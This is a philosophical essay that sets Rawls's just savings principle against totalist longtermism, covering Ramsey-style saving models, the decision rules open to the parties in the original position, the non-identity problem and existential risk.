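# Rawls's just savings principle as an alternative to totalist longtermism

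## Two accounts of what we owe future people

The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed the just savings principle to determine how much each generation must save for later ones. He set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and restated it in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Under the principle, a society must build up enough capital to support just institutions, and then maintain both the institutions and the capital. Justice requires no further accumulation. Longtermism, a more recent view, holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or even the key one. Some of its best-known defenders also accept the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. On totalist longtermism, which combines these two views, even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction has great moral value.

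The two views can disagree about how much to leave to future people, assuming there will be some, and about whether there should be future people at all. An argument that settles one question may not settle the other.

### The original position

Rawls imagines a meeting at which people choose the principles that will govern their society's basic institutions. In this *original position*, each party tries to secure the largest possible share of what Rawls calls primary goods: liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The parties choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. They also don't know which generation they belong to, so they cannot tell whether their society is poor or rich, agricultural or industrial. Since no one can design the principles to favour themselves, Rawls takes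 whatever they would agree on to be fair.

He argues that they would agree on two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. This last condition is the *difference principle*. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, illustrates it with the distributions (3, 3), (4, 6) and (5, 12), where the first number is the worst-off group's level and the second is the best-off group's. A society may move up this list because the worst-off gain at each step. On Picchio's reading of the later Rawls, it need not do so, and its members may prefer to work less and own less. Rawls wrote in the *Restatement* that the difference principle does not require continual economic growth.

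Setting the social minimum raises a problem between generations, because a generation could raise the incomes of its own poor by consuming capital that its grandchildren will need. The difference principle cannot prevent this by itself. Applied across generations, it treats the first and poorest generation as the worst-off group, which later people can do nothing to help. Any saving would then take from the worst-off to give to people who will be richer. Rawls concluded that the difference principle would, if anything, imply no saving at all, and that the problem needed a separate rule.

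### The just savings principle

That rule is a schedule that sets, for each level of wealth, the fraction of its output that a society must save. Rawls never filled in the numbers and doubted that anyone could fix them precisely. He did say that poor societies should save at a low rate, because saving hurts them most, and that the rate should rise as wealth makes the burden lighter. To use invented figures, such a schedule might require 5 per cent of output from a poor farming society, 15 per cent from an industrialising one, and nothing beyond upkeep once just institutions are secure.

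Rawls's just savings principle has two stages. In the *accumulation stage*, each generation adds to the stock of capital. In the *steady-state stage*, net saving may fall to zero, but each generation must still preserve what it inherited. Capital in Rawls's sense includes knowledge, culture, techniques and skills as well as factories, so a generation that maintained its machinery but let its schools and courts decay would fail in its duty. In the 1971 edition, accumulation may stop once just institutions are firmly established. The revised edition changes this condition slightly. As Picchio notes, it adds that society must have effectively realised all the basic liberties, which on a demanding reading puts the end of accumulation further off.

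Rawls insists that the purpose of saving is to make possible just institutions and the "fair value" of liberty, meaning political rights that citizens can really use, and not to make later people richer. The last stage need not be one of abundance, and he thinks great wealth becomes a hindrance beyond some point, since what people want is "meaningful work in free association with others". Citizens may save more for a grand project if they wish, but their successors have no claim of justice to it. The principle therefore sets a ceiling as well as a floor on what justice can demand of a generation. Rawls allows a rate above the ceiling only if the extra saving eases, on balance, the burden of those who bear it.

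Rawls ranks the just savings principle below equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity but above the difference principle. A government may not suspend liberties to build up savings faster, and it may not help today's poor by running down what just institutions will need in the future. Within those limits, it should do as much for the poor as it can.

Philosophers often call a view of this kind *sufficientarian*, because it aims at enough rather than the most. They disagree about how parties who know they are all contemporaries would agree to save anything, and Rawls changed his own answer. The modesty of the principle does not come from counting later people for less, since Rawls rejects *pure time preference*, giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later, as a way for the living to exploit their position in time.

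### The calculation Rawls was reacting to

In his seminar talk *The good news about just saving*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen reads Rawls's theory of saving as largely a response to a tradition in economics. That tradition began in 1928, when the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* traces Ramsey's approach to classical utilitarianism, which takes the good to be the expected sum of utilities over time and across generations. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

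A simple model shows why Rawls was worried. Suppose that capital yields a constant annual return *r*, that people invest whatever they do not consume, and that the population stays constant. Suppose also that when a person's consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value to them of one more unit falls by about *h* per cent. If *h* is 1.5, an extra unit is worth about 35 per cent as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

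A planner who counts all generations equally should go on moving consumption into the future until the return on waiting exactly matches the fall in the value of consumption. If consumption grows at rate *g*, that condition is

*r* = *h* × *g*.

In this economy growth comes only from saving. If society saves a share *s* of its output, capital grows at the rate

*g* = *s* × *r*,

and on the optimal path output and consumption grow at that rate too. Putting the second equation into the first gives

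*s* = 1/*h*.

With *h* at 1.5 the optimal share is two thirds of all output, and with *h* at 2 it is half. The result requires *h* above 1, since at exactly 1 the formula would imply saving everything. The optimal share does not depend on the return *r*. A higher return makes each unit saved more productive, but it also makes the recipients richer, so they need the unit less, and here the two effects cancel.

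If a society produces 100 units, invests 67 at a 5 per cent return and consumes the other 33, its consumption grows at about 3.3 per cent a year. Consumption takes about 33 years to reach 100, the amount the first savers could have consumed at once, and exceeds 900 after a century. The poorest people in the sequence therefore go short for the sake of the richest. Rawls objected to this pattern, and thought it even harder to defend between generations than among contemporaries.

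The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) uses the same model and reaches the same formula, which Arrow credits to Ramsey. Arrow reports estimates of *h* at 1.5 or less, which imply a saving rate of two thirds or more. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey himself conceded that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

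Arrow's remedy was to discount later welfare, tentatively at about 1 per cent a year. Rawls had already rejected this because he thought that anyone who has to adjust a discount rate until the answer looks tolerable has probably started from the wrong principle. Discounting also leaves the optimal saving share high. In the example above, with its 5 per cent return, a pure discount rate of 1 per cent lowers the share only from 67 per cent to about 53 per cent.

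Others defend treating generations equally and doubt the objection that this would require excessive saving. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, consider it the weaker of Arrow's two arguments for discounting. The stronger, in their view, is that equal treatment over an infinite future leads to logical inconsistency. They would discount only for the chance that humanity dies out before later people are born. They argue that any further discounting discriminates by date of birth. At 2 per cent a year, a life that begins 35 years from now would count half as much as one that begins today.

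The two-thirds figure also comes from a very bare model. Capital never suffers diminishing returns, and no technical progress enriches later people without anyone's having saved for it. Either change would usually lower the figure. I would therefore not

 lean on the exact number. The model does show that summing welfare without a discount *can* demand enormous sacrifices, and Rawls claimed no more than that it may.

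Arrow sets population change aside, so his calculation doesn't depend on creating extra people. Rawls's complaint in section 44 was broader because he let population vary. He observed that more capital and better technology could support more people, which would raise the utilitarian total further. Much of the case for totalist longtermism rests on the value of these additional people.

### The longtermist argument

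Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, set out the standard case in three premises.

The first claim is that future people matter morally. Most philosophers, including Rawls, deny that welfare counts for less because it comes later, so he does not dispute this claim.

The second is that there may be a vast number of future people. A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, so humanity would have about 700,000 left if it were typical, and the Earth could in principle sustain human life for at least 500 million. Barrett and Schmidt cite 10<sup>14</sup> future people as a conservative expected number, roughly 10,000 for every person now alive. Estimates that include some chance of space settlement or digital minds range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>.

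The third premise is that we can predictably affect how the long-term future goes. We might avert an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction, or a collapse or oppression from which humanity cannot recover. Or we might put a civilisation that survives anyway on a better course, with less climate damage, for example, or fewer repressive governments. Versions of the premise differ in which of these they stress. The philosopher William MacAskill says that we can make future people's lives go better. *Longtermism*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also includes the possibility that there will be "perhaps no one at all".

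*Weak longtermism* concludes from these premises that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and *strong longtermism* that it is the key one. In his book review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant (2023) objects that the conclusion does not follow. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The objection is fair to the three premises alone, but Barrett and Schmidt's fuller version adds a weighty duty to do good impartially and the claim that effects on the far future are often many orders of magnitude larger than effects on the present. Suppose that extinction would forfeit 10<sup>14</sup> good lives. Cutting its probability by one in a million then adds 100 million lives in expectation. That number measures a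 benefit only if the existence of an additional good life counts as a gain.

### What MacAskill endorses

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known statement of longtermism. Its official thesis is the weak version, which MacAskill also states in a newspaper essay as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our ...". Plant summarizes the book's practical proposals as reducing the chance of premature extinction, strengthening liberal institutions so that moral development can continue, and building up longtermism as a field of research.

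None of this entails the total view. Someone who sees no value in adding people to the world could still accept weak longtermism because they think whoever lives in the far future should have decent governments and a tolerable climate. MacAskill defends the total view separately in the book's eighth chapter, where he rejects the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that it is good to make people happier but morally neutral to create new happy people. He argues that adding happy lives makes the world better. He writes that if future people will be sufficiently well off, a civilisation that is twice as large or lasts twice as long is twice as good.

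Because MacAskill is uncertain which moral theory is right, his considered position is a slightly different view, with a "low but positive critical level". On this view, the value a new life adds is its welfare minus a set threshold. If the threshold is 5, a life at 50 adds 45 and a life at 4 subtracts 1, whereas on the total view the second life would add 4. Plant treats the two views as practically identical when the threshold is low, but notes that raising it would progressively weaken the case for longtermism. Plant also faults MacAskill for presenting his case as uncontroversial when it relies on the total view, which the book defends in about four pages. Many philosophers reject the total view because it implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

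The total view thus combines two claims. The first is that we should sum welfare across generations. Imagine two generations, each with a welfare of 10, and a policy that lowers the first generation's welfare by 3 and raises the second's by 5. The sum rises from 20 to 22, so the policy is an improvement. This is the reasoning behind Ramsey's saving rates, and Rawls rejects it as a basis for justice. The second claim is that additional good lives add value. Suppose that the second generation may never exist. Its absence lowers the sum from 20 to 10, but whether that is a loss depends on whether the welfare people would have counts in favour of creating them. One can accept the first claim and deny the second by summing welfare for any fixed population while remaining neutral about its size. Rawls's case against excessive saving is aimed at the first claim, and it leaves open whether his principle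 applies to extinction.

In his essay, MacAskill asks what you would want people to do now if you knew that you were going to live all the future lives yourself. Someone in that position would accept hardship in the early centuries for the sake of prosperity in later ones. They would also dread extinction, because it would cut their own existence short. A party in Rawls's original position, by contrast, will live only one life, and if it falls in a century of hardship, no later life will make up for it. Rawls denied that principles of justice simply extend to society the reasoning that is rational for one person. His parties also already exist when they choose, so the original position does not obviously tell them what to think about people who might never be born.

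### Rawls and longtermism in print

Few writers have discussed the two views together. Sasha Mudd does so briefly in a 2023 magazine column for Prospect, *Can philosophy help us through the generation wars?* Mudd presents Rawls as a sufficientarian, who holds that our only duty to future people is to help them reach a basic threshold, and then describes longtermism as a recent offshoot of utilitarianism. Mudd does not name the savings principle, and draws on Kant to object that longtermism treats people as means of maximising some other value.

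Barrett and Schmidt wrote in September 2022 that there was "almost no political philosophy explicitly engaging with longtermist thought". They list section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* among earlier work on future generations, most of which, they say, concerns only the near or medium term. They observe that sufficientarian theories of justice may require something different from an impersonal duty to promote the good, but they do not test Rawls's principle against the longtermist case.

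Reviews of MacAskill's book that build on the savings principle are hard to find. Plant's objections concern the moral status of people who may never exist and our poor record of steering the distant future. Plant never mentions Rawls. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) comes closer, since it is about whether just savings is a viable alternative to the utilitarian theory of optimal growth. But that is the dispute with Ramsey, which is about how much to leave future generations.

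None of these works develops the principle at length as a rival to totalist longtermism. Mogensen comes closest, asking whether justice between generations makes the modest demands that Rawls imagined or the exacting ones that consequentialist longtermists favour. Mogensen declines to answer until two questions are settled: what would motivate the parties to save, and how they should reason when the amount they save changes who will ever live, and how many.

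## Why a generation would agree to save, and how much

Rawls's parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Rawls saw that people in this position have no selfish reason to save. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a generation whose predecessors saved can consume 4 units a head if it saves nothing and 3 if it saves. A generation whose predecessors did not save can consume 2 units if it saves nothing and 1 if it saves. In both cases the parties are one unit better off saving nothing, and Rawls notes that "there is nothing the parties can do to affect" whether their predecessors saved.

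The veil of ignorance usually stops the parties from favouring themselves, but Rawls admitted that it fails to do so in one case, saving. The parties all belong to the same generation, so they all gain from consuming more, even if they don't know which generation it is, and the people who lose do not yet exist. Rawls could have included every generation in the original position, but he thought this would "stretch fantasy too far". Instead, he kept the parties as contemporaries and changed what they care about.

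### Family lines

In *A Theory of Justice*, the parties represent family lines in which each generation cares about the next. People who care about their children will want to leave them something, so the parties agree to save.

Jane English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, objected that Rawls put his conclusion into his premises by assuming that the parties care about their children, though he had wanted to assume as little as possible about what they feel. The assumption also doesn't settle how much to save, because it leaves open how much parents care. English asked whether they would starve to put their children through college or merely drive a Datsun instead of a Buick. Some people also have no children, so parental feeling cannot explain why everyone should contribute.

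Family affection also extends only a short way into the future. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, pointed out that parties who love their children and grandchildren can save enough for those two generations and stop. He thought Rawls could not reply that the children will love their own children, and so on down the line. If the parties may take account of the affections their children will have in real life, they may take account of their own too, and then Rawls never needed his special assumption that they care about their descendants. Hubin held that justice requires saving only for the next generation or two, and left later generations to beneficence. That might work for capital, which each generation can top up, but it works badly for natural resources, since a generation could leave its grandchildren plenty of oil and their grandchildren none.

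Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, doubts that lack of love is the problem. Most people care a great deal about their offspring, yet we still have climate change. A society that neglected its descendants would seem unfeeling, but that alone would not show that it was unjust.

### The rule we would want our predecessors to have followed

Rawls later agreed that the family-line answer was defective. In his revised account the parties are self-interested again, but they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They decide what fraction of output they are prepared to save at each level of wealth, assuming that all earlier generations followed the same schedule. A party can therefore no longer plan to inherit savings and pass none on. Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and noted that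 Jane English had reached it independently.

Philosophers disagree about whether the new condition is less arbitrary than the old one. English and Hubin thought that Rawls already had what he needed, since his parties choose principles on the assumption that everyone will comply with them. If that assumption covers earlier generations as well, then, in English's words, "selecting a saving principle would not be contrary to their self-interest". Brandstedt disagrees, reading Rawls's parties as settling what is fair among contemporaries, so that it does not matter whether past generations complied. The condition is then an extra one that serves only to solve the savings problem. Brandstedt would rather add a sixth primary good, the "sustainability of values", arguing that many of people's projects and traditions lose their point unless someone carries them on. That would give the living a reason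 of their own to save, though it seems to support keeping a society going more than making it richer.

The later answer is also unclear about the amount. Mogensen asks what it means to "want" one's predecessors to have followed a rule. If it means the rule one would like best, the parties will ask for a very high rate of saving, because they would benefit from what their predecessors saved. Rawls partly prevents this by requiring the parties to be prepared to save at the same rate themselves. How much they would accept then depends on how they weigh the risk of living early and poor against the chance of living late and rich, which Rawls did not specify. English expected a slow rate and accepted that a society at subsistence level might never have to start saving.

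### The generation that pays first

Rawls's later test appeals to any generation that has predecessors. But the generation that begins the accumulation stage has no predecessors who saved, so it must save without having benefited from anyone else's saving. This is the first generation to set up fair cooperation and give up some consumption for those who follow, though not necessarily the first generation of human beings. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties cannot rule out that they belong to it. Stipulating that they don't would be as arbitrary as stipulating that they care about their descendants.

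Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009), considers the problem contrived, because the loss arises only in moving from an unjust society that saves nothing to a just one that saves. Picchio replies that just institutions are not secure until accumulation ends. If so, Attas's view would make the whole accumulation stage a transition, to which Rawls's principles for a just society would not apply.

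Picchio assigns each generation a numerical general level of income and wealth under each savings rule to see what the parties would do. Just institutions are secure at a level of 5.

| Savings rule | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's just savings principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Permanent growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

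*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 2 without saving and 1 under either of the other savings rules, so maximin selects no saving. Every later generation stays at 2 to spare the first a loss of one unit. Rawls noticed this and did not use maximin for the savings problem, but he did not propose another rule to replace it.

Picchio argues that the savings problem does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Rawls thought maximin sensible when people cannot estimate probabilities, have little to gain above the level it guarantees, and might otherwise end up with something they could hardly accept. In the savings problem, the parties have a lot to gain above the guaranteed level of 2. And because Rawls asks little of poor societies, the first generation's level of 1 is disappointing but bearable. Picchio also rules out maximising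 expected value, because the parties do not know how many generations there will be and so cannot give themselves an equal chance of belonging to each.

The remaining rule is *maximax*, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. Picchio thinks it reasonable when people cannot estimate probabilities, have much to gain, and face no unacceptable outcome. The best outcome is 2 with no saving and 5 under Rawls's principle, so the parties agree to save. But permanent growth offers more than 5, so by the same reasoning they prefer it to Rawls's principle, though Rawls never had them compare the two. The third generation loses a unit under permanent growth, but maximax ignores this because it considers only the best outcomes.

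The growth rule need not be harsh, because technical progress can supply part of the growth and a very rich society might have to improve on its inheritance only slightly. However, growth does not automatically benefit the poor. A move from (5, 12) to (5, 13), where the first number is for the worst-off group, raises the average but leaves that group no better off. Picchio relies on taxes and the social minimum to help the worst-off, as Rawls does during accumulation.

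It is harder to say what keeps maximax from requiring much more saving. Picchio excludes an "extreme" rule, like the one Stalin's five-year plans imposed, because it would override liberty and leave early generations with an outcome they could hardly accept. But maximax depends only on the best outcome, so it protects nobody from lesser hardship. It may not even determine which tolerable rate to adopt, because if wealth can grow without limit at several rates of saving, the best case is unlimited under all of them.

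A referee put a sharper case to Picchio. Under "aggressive" saving, every generation lives at 1 except the last, which consumes everything saved and is richer than any generation under permanent growth. Living at 1 is bearable by stipulation, so maximax picks this rule. Picchio answers that the parties can picture themselves as the first generation but not as the last. People can discover that they are founding a just society, but they cannot know that nobody will come after them unless there is something like an approaching asteroid or mass infertility. Rawls also conceives of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next, with no final generation.

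I don't think this answers the objection, because the objection doesn't depend on there being a last generation. A rule could keep fifty generations at 1 and then let every later one live at 1,000. Those later generations would also have successors, so the parties can imagine belonging to one of them. Picchio's growth rule allows increases to become very small, and if living standards under it level off below 1,000, maximax ranks the rule with fifty poor generations higher.

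Picchio's second reply appeals to reciprocity. Under permanent growth, each generation after the first receives something from its predecessors and adds something for its successors. Under aggressive saving, one generation takes everything. Picchio makes a similar complaint about Rawls's steady state, in which people enjoy the results of earlier sacrifices and make few of their own. The argument is good against aggressive saving but weaker against Rawls. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, states the reciprocity view as a duty to pass on at least as much capital as one inherited, and a generation in the steady state meets that duty.

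### Choosing to save as evidence

Mogensen thinks the argument that self-interested contemporaries would save nothing goes wrong in the theory of rational choice it attributes to them. People who follow *causal decision theory* choose the act they expect to cause the best results, while those who follow *evidential decision theory* choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they were going to choose.

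Newcomb's problem is the standard case for distinguishing causal from evidential decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box, next to an open box containing 1,000 dollars. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put the million in only if she predicted that you would leave the open box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is in the closed one, and they gain the extra 1,000 dollars either way. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains a million.

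Rawls's original argument against saving follows the reasoning of causal decision theory. Whatever earlier generations did, the parties are one unit better off if they consume everything: they get 4 rather than 3 if their predecessors saved, and 2 rather than 1 if they didn't. But the parties also assume that everyone complies with the principles they choose, and Mogensen extends this assumption to past generations. If they choose not to save, they learn that their predecessors did not save, so they can expect 2, not 4, since only people who inherit savings and then break the rule get 4. If they choose Rawls's principle, they learn that they live somewhere in the sequence 1, 3, 5, 5. Their choice is evidence that their ancestors saved, though it did not cause them to.

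This is a cleaner account of why the parties would care about the past than Rawls's condition about what they would "want", but it leaves open how much they would save. Parties who follow evidential decision theory and are as cautious as maximin requires will still choose no saving, because the lowest level they could find themselves at is 2 with no saving and 1 under the other rules. If they instead thought themselves equally likely to belong to any of four generations, their expected level would be 2 with no saving and 3.5 under Rawls's principle. Permanent growth would beat 3.5 only if the fourth generation's level were above 6. Over a longer history, a much smaller advantage per generation would be enough. If later generations live at 5.1 instead of 5, ten of them make up for the unit that the third generation lost.

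An obvious objection is that Mogensen has replaced one convenient assumption with another. Mogensen replies that Rawls's theory relied on evidential reasoning from the start. Rawls ignores possible disagreement between the parties because they are identically situated, so each can expect the others to choose as he does. This treats one party's choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and causal decision theorists may not be entitled to rely on such evidence when choosing. Suppose that two parties get 10 if they agree on principle P, 8 if they agree on Q, and 0 if they disagree. A causal theorist who gives the other party a 30 per cent chance of choosing P expects 3 from P and 5.6 from Q, so he chooses Q, although both would rather have P. An evidential theorist chooses P because he treats his own choice of P as proof that the other will choose it too.

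Mogensen also points out that Rawls's principles govern people's starting places in life. People cannot now cause themselves to have had a better start, but, assuming full compliance, they can learn from their choice of principles what sort of start they had. These arguments make the proposal seem less ad hoc. A causal theorist could still ignore disagreement, for instance by giving P and Q equal chances, and Mogensen does not claim otherwise.

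Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, ask what such parties would choose. They assume that the parties maximise expected well-being, which evidential decision theory permits but does not require. One way of assigning the chances would count every possible future person equally, however unlikely that person is to exist, and lead to an extreme form of longtermism. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject it because, over a series of choices, it can lead the parties to choose a plan that leaves everyone worse off whatever happens. They conclude that the parties would maximise the expected *average* well-being of the people who ever live.

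This is awkward for Rawls because, if the number of people is the same under every savings rule, the rule with the highest average well-being also has the highest total. The parties then face Ramsey's problem again, and in Arrow's simple model the answer was to save two thirds of output. Adding people does not by itself raise the average, so maximizing it matches totalist longtermism only on how much to leave successors.

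### Saving past the steady state

Rawls made saving optional once just institutions were secure. His readers have moved in both directions from there.

Gaspart and Gosseries (2007) set the strictest limit on saving, which they define as passing on more than one inherited. In *Are generational savings unjust?*, they base the duty to accumulate on the priority of equal liberty. Once liberty is secure, they apply the difference principle between generations and hold that further saving is unfair in principle, just as running capital down is. Suppose a society inherits 100 units of capital and could hand on 105. It could instead spend the extra 5 on its own worst-off members, who would otherwise be poorer than the people who receive it. Gaspart and Gosseries allow exceptions, including some cases in which growth is compatible with maximin.

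Attas treats the savings principle as a clause of the difference principle, and permits further saving only if it benefits the least advantaged. In *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017, first published in 2003), Steven Wall thinks that the savings principle rests on giving priority to the worse off. On this view a benefit matters more the poorer its recipient, but a large enough gain to richer people can still outweigh a loss to poorer ones. As Picchio reads Wall, the parties would then choose something close to permanent growth. Wall also concludes that Rawlsians have reason to give up the difference principle itself. Picchio reaches the growth requirement by maximax and rejects Wall's basis for it, because Rawls defended the difference principle by appeal to reciprocity.

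Wall's priority to the worse off would reduce the saving Ramsey's theory requires without eliminating it. It has the same effect as raising *h*, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the simple model, the optimal saving share is 1/*h*, so raising *h* from 2 to 4 lowers it from a half to a quarter, and no value of *h* brings it to zero.

Rawls's contract does not by itself secure his modest limit on saving. The parties prefer more primary goods to less, and their reasons to begin saving also tend to be reasons to continue. The priority of liberty rules out forced labour and five-year plans, but a society can respect everyone's liberties and still tax people heavily for the benefit of richer successors.

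The limit would follow if the parties stopped caring about wealth once just institutions were secure. Any level above 5 would then count as 5, and permanent growth would give 1, 3, 4, 5 against 1, 3, 5, 5 under Rawls's principle. No generation would do better under growth, and the third would do worse. Rawls thought that wealth beyond some point was a hindrance, and his main argument for maximin assumes that the parties care little for gains above a guaranteed minimum. But he did not apply that assumption to saving. A Rawlsian who does so has to explain why English's objection to the family lines, that Rawls had assumed the feeling he needed, does not apply here too.

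## Whether the principle forbids letting humanity end

Suppose a generation maintains its courts, schools and capital but has no children. Rawls's just savings principle requires it to leave its successors enough to keep just institutions going. It has left enough, but nobody inherits it. Whether this generation has acted unjustly depends on how one reads the principle. On a conditional reading, a society must provide for its successors if it has any. On a stronger reading, it must also ensure that just institutions continue, which is impossible without people.

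Rawls never chose between these readings. Porter and Gibbons point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that he did not discuss existential risk in his work and that he seems to have expected economic and technological progress to continue indefinitely.

### Duties to people who may never exist

Barrett and Schmidt give the main argument for the conditional reading. Justice concerns what people owe to one another, so an injustice wrongs someone in particular. A generation that leaves its grandchildren without working courts has wronged those grandchildren. But Barrett and Schmidt ask of future generations, "to whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" The usual case for longtermism avoids this difficulty because it rests on beneficence, and a duty to bring about good outcomes need not be a duty to anyone.

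Rawls recognised a natural duty to support and promote just institutions, and Barrett and Schmidt suggest that people may have such a duty without owing it to anyone. They imagine a button that would remove injustice from a distant country or from the far future. It seems you ought to press it even if you owe nothing in particular to the people it would help. A defender of the stronger reading could say that allowing extinction violates this duty because it would end every just institution.

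It is hard to say exactly what the duty promotes, though. If the aim is to prevent injustice, extinction would achieve it, which many people would take as a reason to reject that aim. If the aim is to increase the total amount of justice, more people would mean more justice, yet few people think a country becomes more just by growing from 10 million citizens to 20 million. A more natural aim is that institutions should be just wherever people live under them, but this duty is again conditional on there being people.

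Even the conditional reading faces the *non-identity problem*. How much a society saves affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations two savings policies will have produced entirely different people. Suppose a society runs down its capital and the people of 2300 live at level 2. If it had saved, different people would have lived at level 5. If a life at 2 is worth living, the people who live it can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to an intuition that the philosopher Derek Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the policy is bad for nobody, even Rawls's modest floor on saving seems to have no basis.

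Rawls's later test, based on what the parties would want their predecessors to have done, has the same problem. Mogensen notes that the parties might want whatever pattern of saving led to their births, in which case any savings policy that past generations followed would count as just.

Jeffrey Reiman gives a Rawlsian answer in *Being Fair to Future People* (2007), which Porter and Gibbons cite on this problem. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties don't know which particular people they are, so they can't favour a policy because it produced them. They can only compare how well people fare under each policy, whoever those people turn out to be. Since 5 is better than 2, they would require the society to save. The people of 2300 can therefore complain that it didn't, even though other people would have benefited from the saving.

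Reiman's answer explains why it doesn't matter which people will exist, but it doesn't show that anyone must exist. The parties can compare a level of 5 with a level of 2, but extinction gives them no level to compare. Counting extinction as zero would treat never existing as a way of faring badly, and Gustafsson and Mogensen doubt that such comparisons make sense. They also see a problem with giving merely possible people a say behind the veil, because principles of justice are supposed to come from those who will live under them.

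Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, imagine someone planting a time bomb in a park, where it kills several children some generations later. Most people would condemn this for the same reasons they would condemn a bomb that kills children today. Those reasons apply whichever children are in the park, but only if there are children.

### What earlier generations should have risked

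Porter and Gibbons think that Rawls's own test leads to a duty to limit existential risk. On their definition, an existential catastrophe, whether extinction or inescapable oppression, permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise two capacities that Rawls considered fundamental, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
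2. No generation would want earlier generations to have run excessive existential risks.
3. The parties would therefore choose principles that require each generation to do what it reasonably can to limit these risks.

In this argument, Porter and Gibbons appeal to each citizen's interest in staying alive and exercising the two capacities, not to total welfare. They also cite Rawls's remark that meeting people's basic needs comes before even the equal liberties.

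The second premise is less secure than it looks. The parties know that they exist, so they know humanity survived whatever risks their ancestors took. For example, an earlier generation might have been able to adopt a technology that had a one in ten chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise its descendants' standard of living from 5 to 10. A self-interested party can ignore the bad outcome, because it would not exist if that had happened, so it would want its ancestors to have taken the gamble. Its only reason to reject a rule allowing the gamble is that its own generation must follow the same rule, and so must accept a one in ten chance of dying.

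Mogensen's account of the parties' reasoning makes the difficulty worse. In it, the parties are already certain that they exist, and nothing they learn from their choice of principle can change this. Their certainty keeps them from approving of whatever past savings policy led to their births, but it also leads them to leave past extinction risks out of their calculations.

The premise is more plausible for dangers that earlier generations pass on. People now alive can wish that their predecessors had not left them nuclear arsenals, just as they can wish to have inherited more capital. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. They argue that a generation facing anything near that risk would reject principles that made it harder to protect itself, even if it set aside all duties to later generations.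 That seems right, but the reason is that people don't want to die, and they could reject such principles without caring whether anyone comes after them.

Porter and Gibbons anticipate the objection that extinction harms only people who will never exist. They reply that duties between generations come from the nature of social justice, which requires cooperation over time, and do not depend on the claims of identifiable individuals. Exposing each successive generation to a higher chance of catastrophe would go against the spirit of that cooperation. This reply answers the non-identity problem well but is weaker on extinction, because it concerns the wrong of passing risks to later generations, and a generation that ended humanity painlessly and by agreement would have no successors to pass them to.

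### Whether survival could outrank democracy

Porter and Gibbons then argue that existential risk gives the parties some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. Voters have little incentive to study complicated dangers, since learning about politics takes effort and brings each of them almost no benefit, and they have little incentive to be rational about politics either. Politicians who want re-election favour policies with visible benefits now. Porter and Gibbons therefore doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, though they accept that other systems might do even worse.

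They would let societies try other systems, such as giving more influence to informed voters or choosing legislators by lot, if these met the other requirements of Rawls's two principles. They don't claim to know which system would be safest, and they leave open whether the case for democracy is stronger overall.

The savings principle is meant to preserve equal political liberty, among other things, so a society that gave up equal votes in order to survive would pass on institutions that were less than just. Rawls also ranked equal liberty above just savings, so a duty based on the savings principle could not justify restricting the vote. Porter and Gibbons avoid this problem by treating survival as a basic need, because Rawls ranked basic needs above liberty. They add that he allowed unequal liberties when the people with less liberty accept them in return for greater protection of their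 other liberties.

Rawls's condition is hard to meet, though. People who lose political influence must gain protection in return, and Porter and Gibbons show only that they might gain it. Their case against democracy also raises the standard they set earlier. Their original argument called for reasonable efforts to limit risk, but here they fault democracy because it may not *minimise* risk. A democracy with strong courts and independent safety agencies could make reasonable efforts even if some untried system would do better.

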